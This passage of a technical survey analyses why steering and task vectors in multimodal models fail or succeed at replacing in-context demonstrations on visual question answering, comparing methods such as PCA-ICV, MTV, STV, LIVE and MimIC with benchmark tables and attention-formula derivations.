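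These lists predict the model's behavior poorly, except for the task vector, whose list matches the errors. PCA-ICV has "yes" and "no" among its top tokens, but the model made only four yes/no hallucinations with it, one fewer than with no vector. The trained vector has "no" on its list, but the model made three such hallucinations with it and does not otherwise say its top tokens. The function vector's list looks irrelevant to the task, but Todd and colleagues showed on text tasks that a vector's top tokens can explain very little of what it does. PCA-ICV and the trained vector also use a different vector at every layer, which one list of ten tokens can hardly represent.

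Steering does not seem to produce such a bias by itself. In a control experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added vectors for various concepts to Claude Opus 4.1 while it answered unrelated yes/no questions. The model did not say "yes" more often, and at very high strengths its replies became incoherent. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) ran a similar test with Qwen and Llama models and found little shift toward "yes" on factual questions; if anything, the probability of "no" rose. However, the same models said "yes" far more often to absurd questions that were closer to the subject of the experiment. Both tests used questions that already called for "yes" or "no", so they cannot rule out that steering might make a model answer "no" when asked for a number. The results still make it more likely that the task vector's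 bias comes from what the vector contains.

That content may come from a single question, because a task vector is the last token's state in one prompt and is not averaged over question types. If the dummy query happened to be a yes/no question, or if the demonstrations included so many that the model predicted another, the state would be biased toward "yes" and "no".

The same lean toward "yes" and "no" may have helped the task vector more than it hurt, because 37% of VQAv2 questions need one of those answers. A 40-point rise in accuracy on these questions, with no change on the others, would account for the vector's entire gain over zero-shot. This would also explain why it gained only two points on OK-VQA, where few answers are "yes" or "no". Accuracy by question type would show whether this happened, but Peng and colleagues did not report it.

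They also did not test the mixture account directly, for example by making a separate vector for each type of question. One of their results counts against its strongest form. The trained vector is the same size as PCA-ICV, with one vector per layer, and it also stays the same for every question. Yet the model answers this mixture of questions more accurately with it than with 32 demonstrations. So one set of vectors can serve all the question types, but it is hard to find by averaging or copying activations.

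### Overwriting the question

Inserting a task vector erases any information about the image and the question stored at the last token. If the vector is inserted after the layers that transfer this information there, later layers don't restore it, and the model produces the same first token for every question.

The accuracy that Peng and colleagues report for each layer shows this happening:

| Layer | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
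|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.18 | 14.40 |
| 5 | 36.41 | 18.06 |
| 10 | 43.68 | 32.50 |
| 12 | 34.32 | 32.68 |
| 13 | 16.91 | 29.38 |
| 17 | 12.94 | 0.94 |
| 23 | 11.44 | 0.29 |

Above layer 12, accuracy falls to between 11% and 17% on VQAv2 and to about 0.3% on OK-VQA. The model may be giving the same short answer, such as "no", to every question, which could score roughly that much on VQAv2 but almost nothing on OK-VQA. This is an inference, because Peng and colleagues ran the sweep to find the best layer and did not inspect the answers, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits both results.

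Overwriting also limits the choice of layer. The vector must come from a layer high enough to encode the task and be inserted at one low enough that the remaining layers can process the question. On simple text tasks, a middle layer meets both conditions well, but on VQAv2 the best compromise recovers only half the benefit of demonstrations.

But overwriting cannot be the main reason training-free vectors fail. The function vector overwrites nothing, and it did much worse than the task vector. Overwriting also doesn't explain the low scores in the first few layers on OK-VQA. The last token's state holds little information that early, so replacing it should be almost harmless, but doing so cut accuracy to half the zero-shot level.

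### Steering too hard

PCA-ICV adds a vector to every token at every layer, so small additions can build up over a model's 32 layers and push its hidden states far from any that occurred in training.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens in the extreme. Suppose one adds $\alpha v$ to all tokens at one layer. The scores for the next token are then

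$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)$$

where $h$ is the original state, LN is the normalization that a model applies before the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and $R(\alpha)$ is everything that the later layers add. These layers normalize their inputs too, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. With a large enough $\alpha$, the term $\alpha v$ dwarfs the other two. The normalization removes its length, and the scores approach $W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(v)$.

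This expression no longer depends on the prompt, so the model gives the same answer to every question. It is almost exactly the calculation used to produce the lists of top tokens. Those lists therefore describe the output of a model steered so strongly that the prompt has no effect. At ordinary steering strengths they are only a rough guide, which may be why they predicted the errors so badly.

PCA-ICV was not at this extreme on VQAv2, since it answered more questions correctly than a model that ignored the question could have. But steering can do damage at much lower strengths. In experiments on eleven language models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that some intermediate strengths made punctuation the most likely next token, which led to degenerate text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also links repetitive and less fluent text to states that drift out of their natural range as the strength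 grows or the additions accumulate over tokens. It reports that safeguards such as restoring each state's original length after steering help considerably.

The most direct evidence on visual questions comes from the four strengths that Peng and colleagues tried for PCA-ICV:

| Strength $\alpha$ | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 29.25 | 30.54 |
| 0.00001 | 30.00 | 30.59 |
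| 0.0001 | 30.06 | 30.23 |
| 0.001 | 30.95 | 30.06 |
| 0.01 | 34.75 | 22.46 |

On OK-VQA, the highest steering strength lowered accuracy by eight points, and the lowest, which hardly changes the model, worked best. Excessive strength is therefore a tested cause of failure on that dataset. Blank answers at the rate seen on VQAv2's "other" questions would more than explain the loss. On VQAv2, the highest strength gave the best accuracy, and an even higher one might have done better. That strength presumably also caused the blank answers, so lowering it would have removed both the blanks and the gains.

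This conflict has some theoretical support. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering strength $\alpha$ increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and that the position of the peak depends on the prompt. A strength that suits yes/no questions may then be too high for questions about objects. They also proved that, for small $\alpha$, steering worsens the model's predictions on its training text in proportion to $\alpha^2$. That result assumes the model already predicts the text perfectly, so it does not rule out gains on a task where the model starts out badly.

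Adding the vectors to fewer layers is not a simple solution either. On text tasks, Brumley and colleagues found that PCA-ICV always steered less effectively when they added it to fewer layers, while function vectors began to make the text less fluent when they added them to more than two.

The way PCA-ICV works suggests why the meaningless answers were so often line breaks. Its vector points from the representation of a question alone toward the representation of the question with its answer. In the prompts that Jiang and colleagues used with the same model, a line break follows every demonstration's answer. Adding the vector may therefore make the model act as if it had already answered, so that a line break is the likely next token. On yes/no questions, the vector also makes "yes" and "no" more likely, which could outweigh this effect. The explanation fits the error counts but is untested.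 One could test it by building the vector from demonstrations whose answers are followed by something other than a line break.

### Comparing the shifts

Peng and colleagues also measured whether each vector moves the model in the same direction as demonstrations do. For 200 questions, they took the hidden state of the first answer token in three runs: without demonstrations ($r_0$), with 32 of them ($r_{\mathrm{ICL}}$) and with a steering vector ($r_v$). The shift similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

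$$\cos\big(r_v - r_0,\; r_{\mathrm{ICL}} - r_0\big)$$

A value of 1 means the vector and the demonstrations move the state in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated.

| | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | −0.106 | 0.218 |
| PCA-ICV | 0.027 | −0.190 |
| Task vector | 0.486 | 0.326 |
| Trained vector | 0.742 | 0.829 |

On both benchmarks, the methods rank in the same order by similarity as by accuracy. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that a good vector works by reproducing the shift that demonstrations cause. But they compared only four methods, a small sample for this conclusion, and they trained the most accurate vector partly to match the model's outputs when given demonstrations, so its high similarity is unsurprising.

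Measuring both changes from $r_0$ also inflates their similarity, even when the end points have nothing in common. If $r_0$, $r_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ and $r_v$ were three unrelated vectors of equal length, the expected cosine would be about 0.5, not 0. Any method that moves the state a long way, in whatever direction, therefore has an advantage over one that barely moves it. Much of the task vector's 0.486 on VQAv2 may come from this shared starting point, while the trained vector's scores are clearly higher.

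The cosine also ignores how far the state moves and is measured only at the first token of the answer. On VQAv2, PCA-ICV's shift was almost perpendicular to the demonstrations' shift but still raised accuracy by 5.5 points, so a vector can evidently improve the score without doing what demonstrations do.

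## Choosing which attention heads receive the vector

The training-free vectors that failed on visual questions were all added to hidden states. Peng and colleagues varied the layer and the strength, but they did not add vectors to particular attention heads. Even the function vector, which comes from selected heads, is added back into the model as a single sum. The vectors may therefore have held useful information but been added in the wrong place.

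Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024) give the best-known version of this argument in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*. They record each head's output on prompts that contain demonstrations, average the outputs, and put the averages back into a chosen set of heads. On one benchmark, this method beat prompting with eight demonstrations on all four models they tested.

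### Multimodal Task Vectors

Huang and colleagues started from the limited length of prompts. Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba, accepts 8,192 tokens and uses 256 for each image, so 32 images would fill the prompt before any text. In slides about the work, Huang and colleagues report that images take up 93.4% of the tokens in VizWiz prompts and 91.6% in OK-VQA prompts. Their method, Multimodal Task Vectors (MTV), spreads the demonstrations over many short prompts:

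1. They run the model on 100 prompts, each with four demonstrations and a query, and average each head's output at the last token. This uses 400 demonstrations.
2. They choose a set of heads with 100 further labelled examples, which have the same format as the questions the model will face later.
3. When a new query arrives, they replace the chosen heads' outputs with the averages from step 1.

If $z_j(I_t)$ is the output of head $j$ on prompt $I_t$, and $\lambda$ is the chosen set of heads, then

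$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_j(I_t), \qquad z_j(x) \leftarrow \mu_j \quad \text{for every } j \in \lambda$$

MTV's averages are much like those used to build a function vector. The main difference is in step 2, where MTV selects a set of heads that work well together on a particular task. Todd and colleagues scored each head separately and used the same heads for every task.

Idefics2 has 1,024 heads, far too many to try every combination. MTV instead gives each head a probability $\pi_j$ of being in the set. Each trial draws a set $m$ at random, replaces those heads' outputs and measures the loss $L(m)$, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the probabilities using

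$$\nabla_\pi\, \mathbb{E}[L(m)] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(m)\, \nabla_\pi \log p_\pi(m)\big]$$

A step against this gradient makes sets with low losses more likely. The formula uses only the loss of each set, so it doesn't require gradients through the model itself. However, the search is noisy because each trial yields only one number for judging a thousand yes-or-no choices.

MTV avoids several of the suspected causes of failure. Averaging over 100 queries removes most traces of any single one, whereas a task vector may retain traces of its dummy query. The heads outside the set still bring information about the image and the question to the last token, so the insertion does not erase the query. MTV also has no strength to set, because the inserted values are averages of the heads' own outputs.

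### Results on four models

Huang and colleagues tested MTV on two visual question answering benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | VizWiz, zero-shot | VizWiz, 8-shot | VizWiz, MTV | OK-VQA, zero-shot | OK-VQA, 8-shot | OK-VQA, MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 35.2 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Idefics2-8B | 31.3 | 43.8 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 28.0 | 44.2 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
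| MANTIS-LLaMA3-8B | 36.3 | 27.5 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

On VizWiz, MTV scored 10 to 27 points higher than zero-shot prompting. On OK-VQA, it improved on zero-shot by almost eight points with VILA but by less than four with each of the other models, and with Qwen-VL, prompting with four demonstrations did just as well as MTV.

The contrast may come from the answers rather than the images. Many VizWiz questions have the same correct reply, "unanswerable", which a model may rarely give unprompted. A vector that conveys this convention could raise the score a lot without helping the model see or reason. OK-VQA has no comparable stock reply. Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately would show how much of the VizWiz gain comes from this convention.

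On the same model, Qwen-VL, the older function vector method scored 36.4% on VizWiz and 59.0% on OK-VQA, about a point or less above zero-shot. Visual task vectors, another older method, developed for image-only models, did about the same. Huang and colleagues attribute MTV's higher scores to choosing the values and the heads in separate steps. But visual task vectors also use fewer demonstrations, with only one in each prompt, so comparing them with MTV does not isolate the effect of the choice of heads.

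Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of data for Qwen-VL on VizWiz. Accuracy was highest with 16 demonstrations per prompt and, in a separate test, with about 1,000 examples in total.

Heads chosen for one benchmark can also improve results on another, though by less. VILA reached 38.3% on OK-VQA with heads chosen on VizWiz, a gain about 70% as large as the one it made with heads chosen on OK-VQA itself. If this held more widely, an operator could search for heads once and then compute only new averages for each similar task.

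Huang and colleagues also tested MTV on recognizing species of flowers and birds. The prompt shows one image of the same species as the query image and one of a different species, and the model must identify which one matches the query. Qwen-VL was barely better than guessing, with 55.0% on flowers and 56.5% on birds. MTV raised these scores to 78.1% and 80.0%. The other three models already scored between 83% and 89%, and gained one to six points.

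The test species were not among those used to make the vectors, so the vectors cannot have supplied the species' names or appearance. They must have conveyed something more general, such as how to compare the query with the two examples or how to phrase the reply. In this test, though, the vectors supplement a demonstration in the prompt rather than replace it.

### Finding the heads that respond to demonstrations

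*Where and What Matters* (Ma, Gou and colleagues, 2025) criticizes MTV because repeated searches picked different heads, some of which had little or no effect on the answer, and because using a single average per head combines demonstrations that may have little in common. Its alternative, the Sensitivity-aware Task Vector (STV), changes both the search and the averaging.

To find the heads, they run each query $x_t$ with and without demonstrations and measure how far each head's output moves:

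$$\bar\Delta_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert z_j(I_t) - z_j(x_t) \big\rVert_2$$

They keep the 64 heads whose activations change the most. Roughly the same heads stood out with 100 samples as with 500, but the pattern differed between Qwen-VL and Idefics2, and between VizWiz and OK-VQA on the same model. The difference between benchmarks is slightly at odds with the partial success of reusing heads from another benchmark in VILA.

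To find the values to insert, the method collects the outputs of each chosen head over many prompts with demonstrations and sorts them into 16 clusters. The center of each cluster becomes a candidate. REINFORCE then learns which candidate to insert in each head, with a higher reward when the right answer becomes more probable. After this search, every query gets the same values.

On VizWiz, STV scored 58.3% with Qwen-VL and 60.6% with Idefics2, 12.7 and 8.1 points more than MTV. Qwen-VL with 32 demonstrations in the prompt scored 49.8%, and 64 demonstrations exhausted the processor's memory. Choosing a more representative set of demonstrations raised STV's score to 61.9%.

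The lead on OK-VQA is much less certain. Ma and colleagues report 61.9% for STV and 60.5% for MTV with Qwen-VL, but Huang and colleagues had reported 62.0% for MTV. On Idefics2, STV leads by 1.1 points. Over five benchmarks, including one on textures called DTD, STV averages 72.9% on Qwen-VL and 76.8% on Idefics2, compared with 68.1% and 73.6% for MTV. (These averages are recalculated from the individual scores, because a few of the published ones are off by up to 0.8 points.)

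Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of which heads they chose from the effect of which values they inserted, using Qwen-VL on VizWiz. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 49.2% as they inserted values into more of the sensitive heads, and the clustered candidates added another 9.1 points. They attribute the first 14 points to location, but this overstates its effect because the baseline model had no values inserted. A fair test of location would compare the sensitive heads with the same number of randomly chosen ones.

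Accuracy fell sharply once the number of replaced heads went much above 300. This suggests that overwriting too many heads does harm, as would be expected if the remaining heads carry information about the image and the question to the last token.

The sensitivity score measures how far a head's output moves when demonstrations are present, but ignores the direction. One head might always move the same way, while another copies something different from each set of demonstrations. Both could get the same high score, but a fixed value can replace only the first head's output. Having 16 candidates to choose from doesn't solve this, because the method must still use the same one for every query.

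### Labels and search time

Neither method is fully training-free. Both take the inserted values from the model's own activations, but they use correct answers to decide which values go into which heads. For Idefics2, MTV learns 1,024 probabilities, one per head, and STV learns the same number, 16 for each of 64 heads. LIVE, the trained vector of Peng and colleagues, has about 131,000 values, so labels can shape the vectors far less in MTV and STV. Using labels still makes a comparison with eight demonstrations uneven, because an operator with 500 labelled examples could also use them for training.

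When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-VL on as many VizWiz examples as MTV had used, it reached 62.0% on VizWiz, 16 points above MTV and almost four above STV. In tests by Ma and colleagues, LoRA reached only 44.3%. Fine-tuning on VizWiz also cut the model's accuracy on OK-VQA from 58.6% to 25.1%, which both teams cite in favor of their own methods. This is a real drawback of fine-tuning, but the comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned model had learned only from VizWiz, while the OK-VQA scores of 62.0% for MTV and 61.9% for STV come from vectors made with OK-VQA examples.

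The search also takes time. Ma and colleagues found that MTV took 6,000 seconds to choose its heads on VizWiz, while STV took 88 seconds. STV's figure doesn't include the time it spends searching for values.

The longer search is worthwhile only if there are enough queries. On VILA, Huang and colleagues measured 1.1 minutes per 100 queries with no demonstrations and 3.1 minutes with eight. If a query with MTV takes no longer than a zero-shot one, as they expect once the vectors are ready, MTV saves two minutes per 100 queries compared with using eight demonstrations. A search of 6,000 seconds would then take about 5,000 queries to recoup. This estimate is rough because the search and query times come from different models and processors. Memory is less of an obstacle, since making the vectors on VILA took 19.8 GB, slightly less than running the model with 16 demonstrations.

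### Task states that pass between text and images

Work other than MTV and STV also supports extraction. If LMMs form compact task states, a state made from text examples might also work when the query is an image. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested this in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, using simple tasks such as matching a country to its capital or currency, or an animal to its Latin name. They specified each task with text examples, image examples or a written instruction, and took the hidden state near the end of the prompt.

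The task vectors grouped by task however the task was specified, but the representations of the examples themselves did not. Luo and colleagues then inserted vectors from prompts in one modality into queries in the other, and found that the model shares task information between text and images. An operator could therefore make some vectors from text examples alone, which need far fewer tokens than images.

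This suggests that images alone don't prevent task vectors from being extracted. But these tasks are as uniform as the text tasks on which task vectors already worked, so the results provide little evidence about whether one vector can work for a mixture of questions.

There is also evidence that a few heads hold much of the information a task needs. *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) describes a classifier built on head outputs. For each head, it averages the outputs over about 20 examples per class, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. It keeps the 20 most accurate heads, fewer than 5% of the total, and combines their predictions by vote. Because the method only reads head outputs, it shows where class information is available but not whether inserting vectors into the same heads would change the model's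 answers.

The evidence on writing to heads is stronger for text. *Soft Injection of Task Embeddings Outperforms Prompt-Based In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces SITE, which takes its values from demonstrations and trains only a weight for each head that sets how much of the extracted value the head receives. In Ding and colleagues' tests on the 18 text tasks, SITE averaged 91.0%, about the same as 15 demonstrations and 15 points more than task vectors. The extracted values were evidently good enough for those tasks, since learning where to put them and how strongly was enough to roughly match the demonstrations.

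### How the extracted vectors compare with trained ones

Ding and colleagues also ran MTV and STV on Idefics2 and Qwen-VL, along with LIVE and Jiang and colleagues' trained method, MimIC. They used the same five benchmarks as Ma and colleagues and repeated each run three times. They used instruction-tuned versions of the models, so the zero-shot scores differ from the earlier ones. The averages in the table are in percent and cover all five benchmarks.

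| | Idefics2, VizWiz | Idefics2, OK-VQA | Idefics2, average | Qwen-VL, VizWiz | Qwen-VL, OK-VQA | Qwen-VL, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 37.7 | 49.4 | 70.6 | 45.5 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| MTV | 50.9 | 50.3 | 75.7 | 52.5 | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| STV | 61.4 | 49.4 | 76.7 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 74.5 |
| LIVE | 59.7 | 54.1 | 77.7 | 62.4 | 53.9 | 73.7 |
| MimIC | 68.5 | 59.3 | 81.2 | 67.8 | 55.2 | 82.1 |

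Selecting heads helps. On average, MTV and STV beat both zero-shot prompting and four demonstrations with both models. Four demonstrations averaged 69.7% on Idefics2 and 73.5% on Qwen-VL. Task vectors and PCA-ICV stayed near zero-shot on Idefics2. Ding and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to exaggerate the results for MTV or STV.

The large gains on VizWiz reappear, but neither method beats zero-shot by even one point on OK-VQA. On Idefics2, STV's OK-VQA score matches the zero-shot score to two decimal places and doesn't vary between runs, which suggests that the vectors left the answers essentially unchanged. LIVE and MimIC gained 4.7 and 9.9 points there. So choosing heads carefully largely fails to fix the weakness on OK-VQA that Peng and colleagues found in the older vectors, at least on this model.

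The ranking is less clear with Qwen-VL. The two extraction methods, MTV and STV, both beat LIVE on average, and the two trained methods, LIVE and MimIC, both made the model worse on OK-VQA. Only MimIC beat both extraction methods on average with both models. MTV did particularly well on the three classification tasks with Qwen-VL, scoring about 94% on each.

The repeated runs also support the complaint that MTV's search is unstable. MTV's VizWiz scores had a standard deviation of 4.9 points on Idefics2 and 6.4 on Qwen-VL, compared with less than one point for STV on both models. But on the texture task with Qwen-VL, STV's standard deviation was 8.9 points and its average score was 18 points below MTV's.

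Ma and colleagues found that the older training-free vectors cut Idefics2's accuracy at classifying flowers from 82.8% to 51.0% with a task vector and 48.6% with PCA-ICV, about what guessing would give. This earlier result looks doubtful because Ding and colleagues saw no such collapse. Ma and colleagues may have tuned the older methods poorly, which would exaggerate the benefit of choosing heads.

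None of these tests used VQAv2, the benchmark on which Peng and colleagues counted yes/no hallucinations and blank answers. MTV and STV may well prevent those errors, since they select heads that make correct answers more probable, but the published scores do not show whether they do.

Ding and colleagues conclude that fitting the values to the answer matters more than choosing where to add them. They point out that their own method, which trains two vectors and adds them to the model's input, beats STV on average although both store 8,192 numbers. But the two methods differ both in where they intervene and in how they obtain their values, so the comparison does not show which difference matters more. A cleaner experiment would keep the 64 heads that STV selects and train the inserted values by gradient descent. A large gain would suggest that the problem is how STV extracts its values, while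 a small gain would suggest that the heads are wrong or that no fixed set of values is enough.

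## What a fixed vector can reproduce of the effect of demonstrations

Training-free vectors, MTV and STV all make the same change for every query, whereas demonstrations move an attention head's output by an amount that depends on the query. The attention formula gives this dependence exactly.

### The attention identity

Take one attention head and one token of the query, with query vector $q$. This token can attend to the demonstrations, with keys $K_D$ and values $V_D$, and to the query's own image and text, with keys $K$ and values $V$. The head weights each token in proportion to $e^{q \cdot k}$, where $k$ is that token's key. If $Z_1$ is the sum of these exponentials over the demonstrations $D$, and $Z_2$ is the sum over the query's own tokens $Q$, the output is

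$$\frac{\sum_{i \in D} e^{q \cdot k_i} v_i + \sum_{j \in Q} e^{q \cdot k_j} v_j}{Z_1 + Z_2}$$

Dividing the first sum by $Z_1$ gives the output the head would have if it saw only the demonstrations, $\mathrm{SA}(q, K_D, V_D)$, where SA stands for self-attention. Dividing the second by $Z_2$ gives its output if it saw only the query's own tokens, $\mathrm{SA}(q, K, V)$. Therefore

$$\text{output} = (1-\mu)\,\mathrm{SA}(q, K, V) + \mu\,\mathrm{SA}(q, K_D, V_D), \qquad \mu = \frac{Z_1}{Z_1 + Z_2}$$

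Here $\mu$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the demonstrations (unrelated to the averages $\mu_j$ in MTV). The identity is exact, and it shows that demonstrations both add content of their own and scale what the head reads from the query by $1-\mu$, which can shrink it severely. With the Idefics2 prompts that Ding and colleagues timed, a head that attended equally to every token would give 88% of its attention to eight demonstrations and 97% to 32. Real heads are more selective, so their shares vary widely.

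Before the work on multimodal models, *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) derived the same weighted-average identity for prefix tuning, which places trained keys and values before those computed from the input.

### Three versions of the same equation

LIVE, MimIC and a newer method from *HiFICL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) all start from this identity to train a substitute for demonstrations. Each arranges the terms differently and then replaces a different part with something fixed.

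| | Form of the identity | What stays fixed | What varies with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | $\mu\,\mathrm{SA}(\text{demos}) + (1-\mu)\,\mathrm{SA}(\text{query})$ | Direction and size, per layer | Nothing |
| MimIC | $\mathrm{SA}(\text{query}) + \mu\,[\mathrm{SA}(\text{demos}) - \mathrm{SA}(\text{query})]$ | Direction, per head | Size |
| HiFICL | $(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{SA}(\text{query}) + \beta V_D$ | Trained keys and values, per head | $\mu$ and $\beta$ |

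In LIVE, Peng and colleagues replace the demonstrations' own output, which they call the shift, with a trained vector times a trained strength. They add this product to the hidden states after each layer and leave out the factor $1-\mu$, so the query's contribution keeps its full weight.

Jiang and colleagues call the whole change that demonstrations cause, $\mu\,[\mathrm{SA}(\text{demos}) - \mathrm{SA}(\text{query})]$, the "shift". MimIC replaces the bracketed difference with one trained vector per head, and a small linear function of $q$ helps set the vector's size.

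In HiFICL's version, $\beta$ lists the weights that the head gives to the individual demonstration tokens, which add up to $\mu$. Li and colleagues train a few artificial keys and values for each head, and the softmax computes $\mu$ and $\beta$ from them for each query. Their choice of what to train is new. Jiang and colleagues had already written down the same exact formula, although Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods approximated an effect whose exact form was already in the attention formula.

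If HiFICL took its fixed keys and values from real demonstrations, it would just be storing and reusing them, which loses nothing. Instead, it uses eight trained key-value pairs per head. On Idefics2, eight real demonstrations take up about 900 tokens, so each trained pair has to replace more than a hundred real ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a head's output is a single number, and the demonstrations contribute 1.0 to each of two queries. The queries differ in their own output and in how much attention they give to the demonstrations:

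| | Own output | $\mu$ | Output with demonstrations | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Query B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.7 | 0.1 |

A fixed vector has to add the same amount to A and B. Adding the average shift of 0.35 takes A to 0.55 and B to 0.95. Both are then off by 0.25, and any other fixed addition would leave one of them off by more.

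Now let the size of the addition vary with the query, so that it is $\mu v$ for a fixed $v$. Query A needs $v = 0.8$ and query B needs $v = 0.4$. The best compromise, $v = 0.7$, misses both by 0.075, which is a large improvement but not exact. Keeping the factor $1-\mu$ fits both queries, because the vector then only has to store the demonstrations' contribution, which is 1.0 in both cases.

The example slightly understates what MimIC can do, because MimIC learns its sizes and does not have to use the true $\mu$. With $v = 1$ and sizes of 0.6 and 0.1, it would fit both queries exactly. This is possible because the output is a single number, so every difference is a multiple of $v$. Suppose instead that the output has two components, the demonstrations contribute (1, 1), and the queries' own outputs are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The differences are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles,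 so no single vector can be scaled to match both.

The example also makes all three methods look better than they should, because it assumes that the demonstrations contribute the same thing to every query. A counting question may attend to a counting demonstration, and a question about color to a different one. A single stored output can't reproduce this variation, but a set of stored keys and values can, at least in principle, because the attention weights over them depend on the query.

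MTV replaces a head's output instead of adding to it. In the example, replacing both outputs with their average, 0.75, would miss each by 0.05. The error is this small only because the demonstrations happen to bring the two outputs close together. It would be much larger in a head whose output depends mostly on the query's image.

Adding a fixed vector would reproduce the effect of the demonstrations exactly if $\mu$ and both outputs were the same for every query. Simple text tasks, whose prompts may differ by only one word, probably come closer to meeting this condition than visual questions do.

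### One vector per head or one per layer

Jiang and colleagues also object that LIVE and other earlier methods add their vectors after the MLP, although the shift arises in the attention step. Their other objection is that these methods use one vector for the whole layer, although each head has its own shift.

The second objection has force only when the sizes vary. A layer multiplies the output of each head $j$ by a matrix $W_j$ and adds the results to the hidden state. If every head adds a fixed vector $v_j$, the total is $\sum_j W_j v_j$, which is just another fixed vector, and one vector per layer could do the same job if it went in straight after attention. With sizes $s_j(q)$ that depend on the query, the total becomes

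$$\sum_j s_j(q)\, W_j v_j$$

and its direction changes from query to query. Idefics2 has 32 heads in each layer, so MimIC's combined shift can point in many directions even though each head's part of it can point in only one. The limit in the worked example is therefore much looser for a whole layer than for a single head.

### From one head to the whole model

In ablations, making the size depend on the query and keeping the factor $1-\mu$ each improve accuracy on visual questions by only about one to two points. This is less than the worked example might suggest, because the example covers one head in one layer, and a model has many layers that can compensate for each other.

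The identity also captures only part of the effect of demonstrations in later layers. Ding and colleagues point out that in a model with several layers, $\mathrm{SA}(q, K, V)$ need not equal the head's output on a prompt without demonstrations, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as independent of them. By the second layer, the query's hidden states already contain information from the demonstrations, so $q$, $K$ and $V$ have all changed. The true difference between runs with and without demonstrations therefore includes these changes as well as the shift in the formula. The identity also does not cover the cross-attention layers that bring images into Idefics-9b, because it describes self-attention over a single sequence.

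The changes to $q$ matter because added keys alone cannot change how a head divides its attention among the query's own tokens. Demonstrations multiply the weights of all these tokens by the same factor, so if $q$ and the existing keys stay the same, a head that gave the image twice as much attention as the question still does. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the common view that trained prefixes cannot alter attention patterns, and reports experiments in which they altered them significantly. The two positions are compatible because a long prefix can take most of a head's attention without changing the ratios among the other tokens, and its effect on the hidden states can change those ratios in later layers.

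A fixed vector can change the ratios too, if it goes in before the head computes $q$. Suppose it changes $q$ by a fixed amount $b$. The ratio between the weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ of two tokens then changes by

$$\Delta \log \frac{w_i}{w_j} = (k_i - k_j) \cdot b$$

The keys come from the query's own image and text, so the same $b$ can direct attention to a bus in one photograph and a dog in another. The MLPs and normalization steps in later layers can also make a fixed vector's effect vary with the query.

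Ding and colleagues' method adds two trained vectors to the model's input, one to the last few tokens before the answer and the other to the rest of the query. On VQAv2, they found that the same two vectors moved LLaVA-Interleave's final-token states in a different direction for each type of answer. Among questions about objects, the vectors also separated the states by the category of object.

On Idefics2, most of the change caused by the vector added to the last few tokens was common to all prompts. The change caused by the vector added to the image and question tokens became specific to each prompt from the middle layers on. This difference would be expected if variation comes mainly from passing through attention, since the second vector can affect the answer only through attention.

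Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, give a reason to expect limited variation across queries. They found that a task vector's effect travels through the layers largely linearly. The model mostly rotates vectors inserted early toward task-relevant directions, and mostly rescales those inserted late. If the rotation is much the same for every query, the final effect will be too. Their result fits what Ding and colleagues saw for the vector on the last few tokens, where task vectors are inserted, but fits less well with what they saw for the other vector.

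Ding and colleagues proved that, for small changes and under a technical condition on the layers, some change to the input embeddings has the same effect on the first answer token as any set of vectors added throughout the model. But the proof allows a different change for every token of every prompt, so it does not show that one shared vector is enough. A vector added after the last layer can affect only the first token of the answer, and only through the final token of the prompt. When Ding and colleagues moved their vectors from the input to later layers, the gains shrank, and in two of four tests the model scored below its zero-shot score.

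It is also unclear whether a vector should reproduce everything demonstrations do. LIVE leaves the query's own contribution at full weight, and Idefics-9b answered more accurately with LIVE than with the 32 demonstrations LIVE was trained to imitate. If demonstrations sometimes reduce accuracy by drawing attention away from the image, omitting the factor $1-\mu$ may help. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

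### The rank limit on task vectors

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues) conjectures that a task vector is a blend of the demonstrations. If so, it should work like a single demonstration, which would limit the tasks it can convey.

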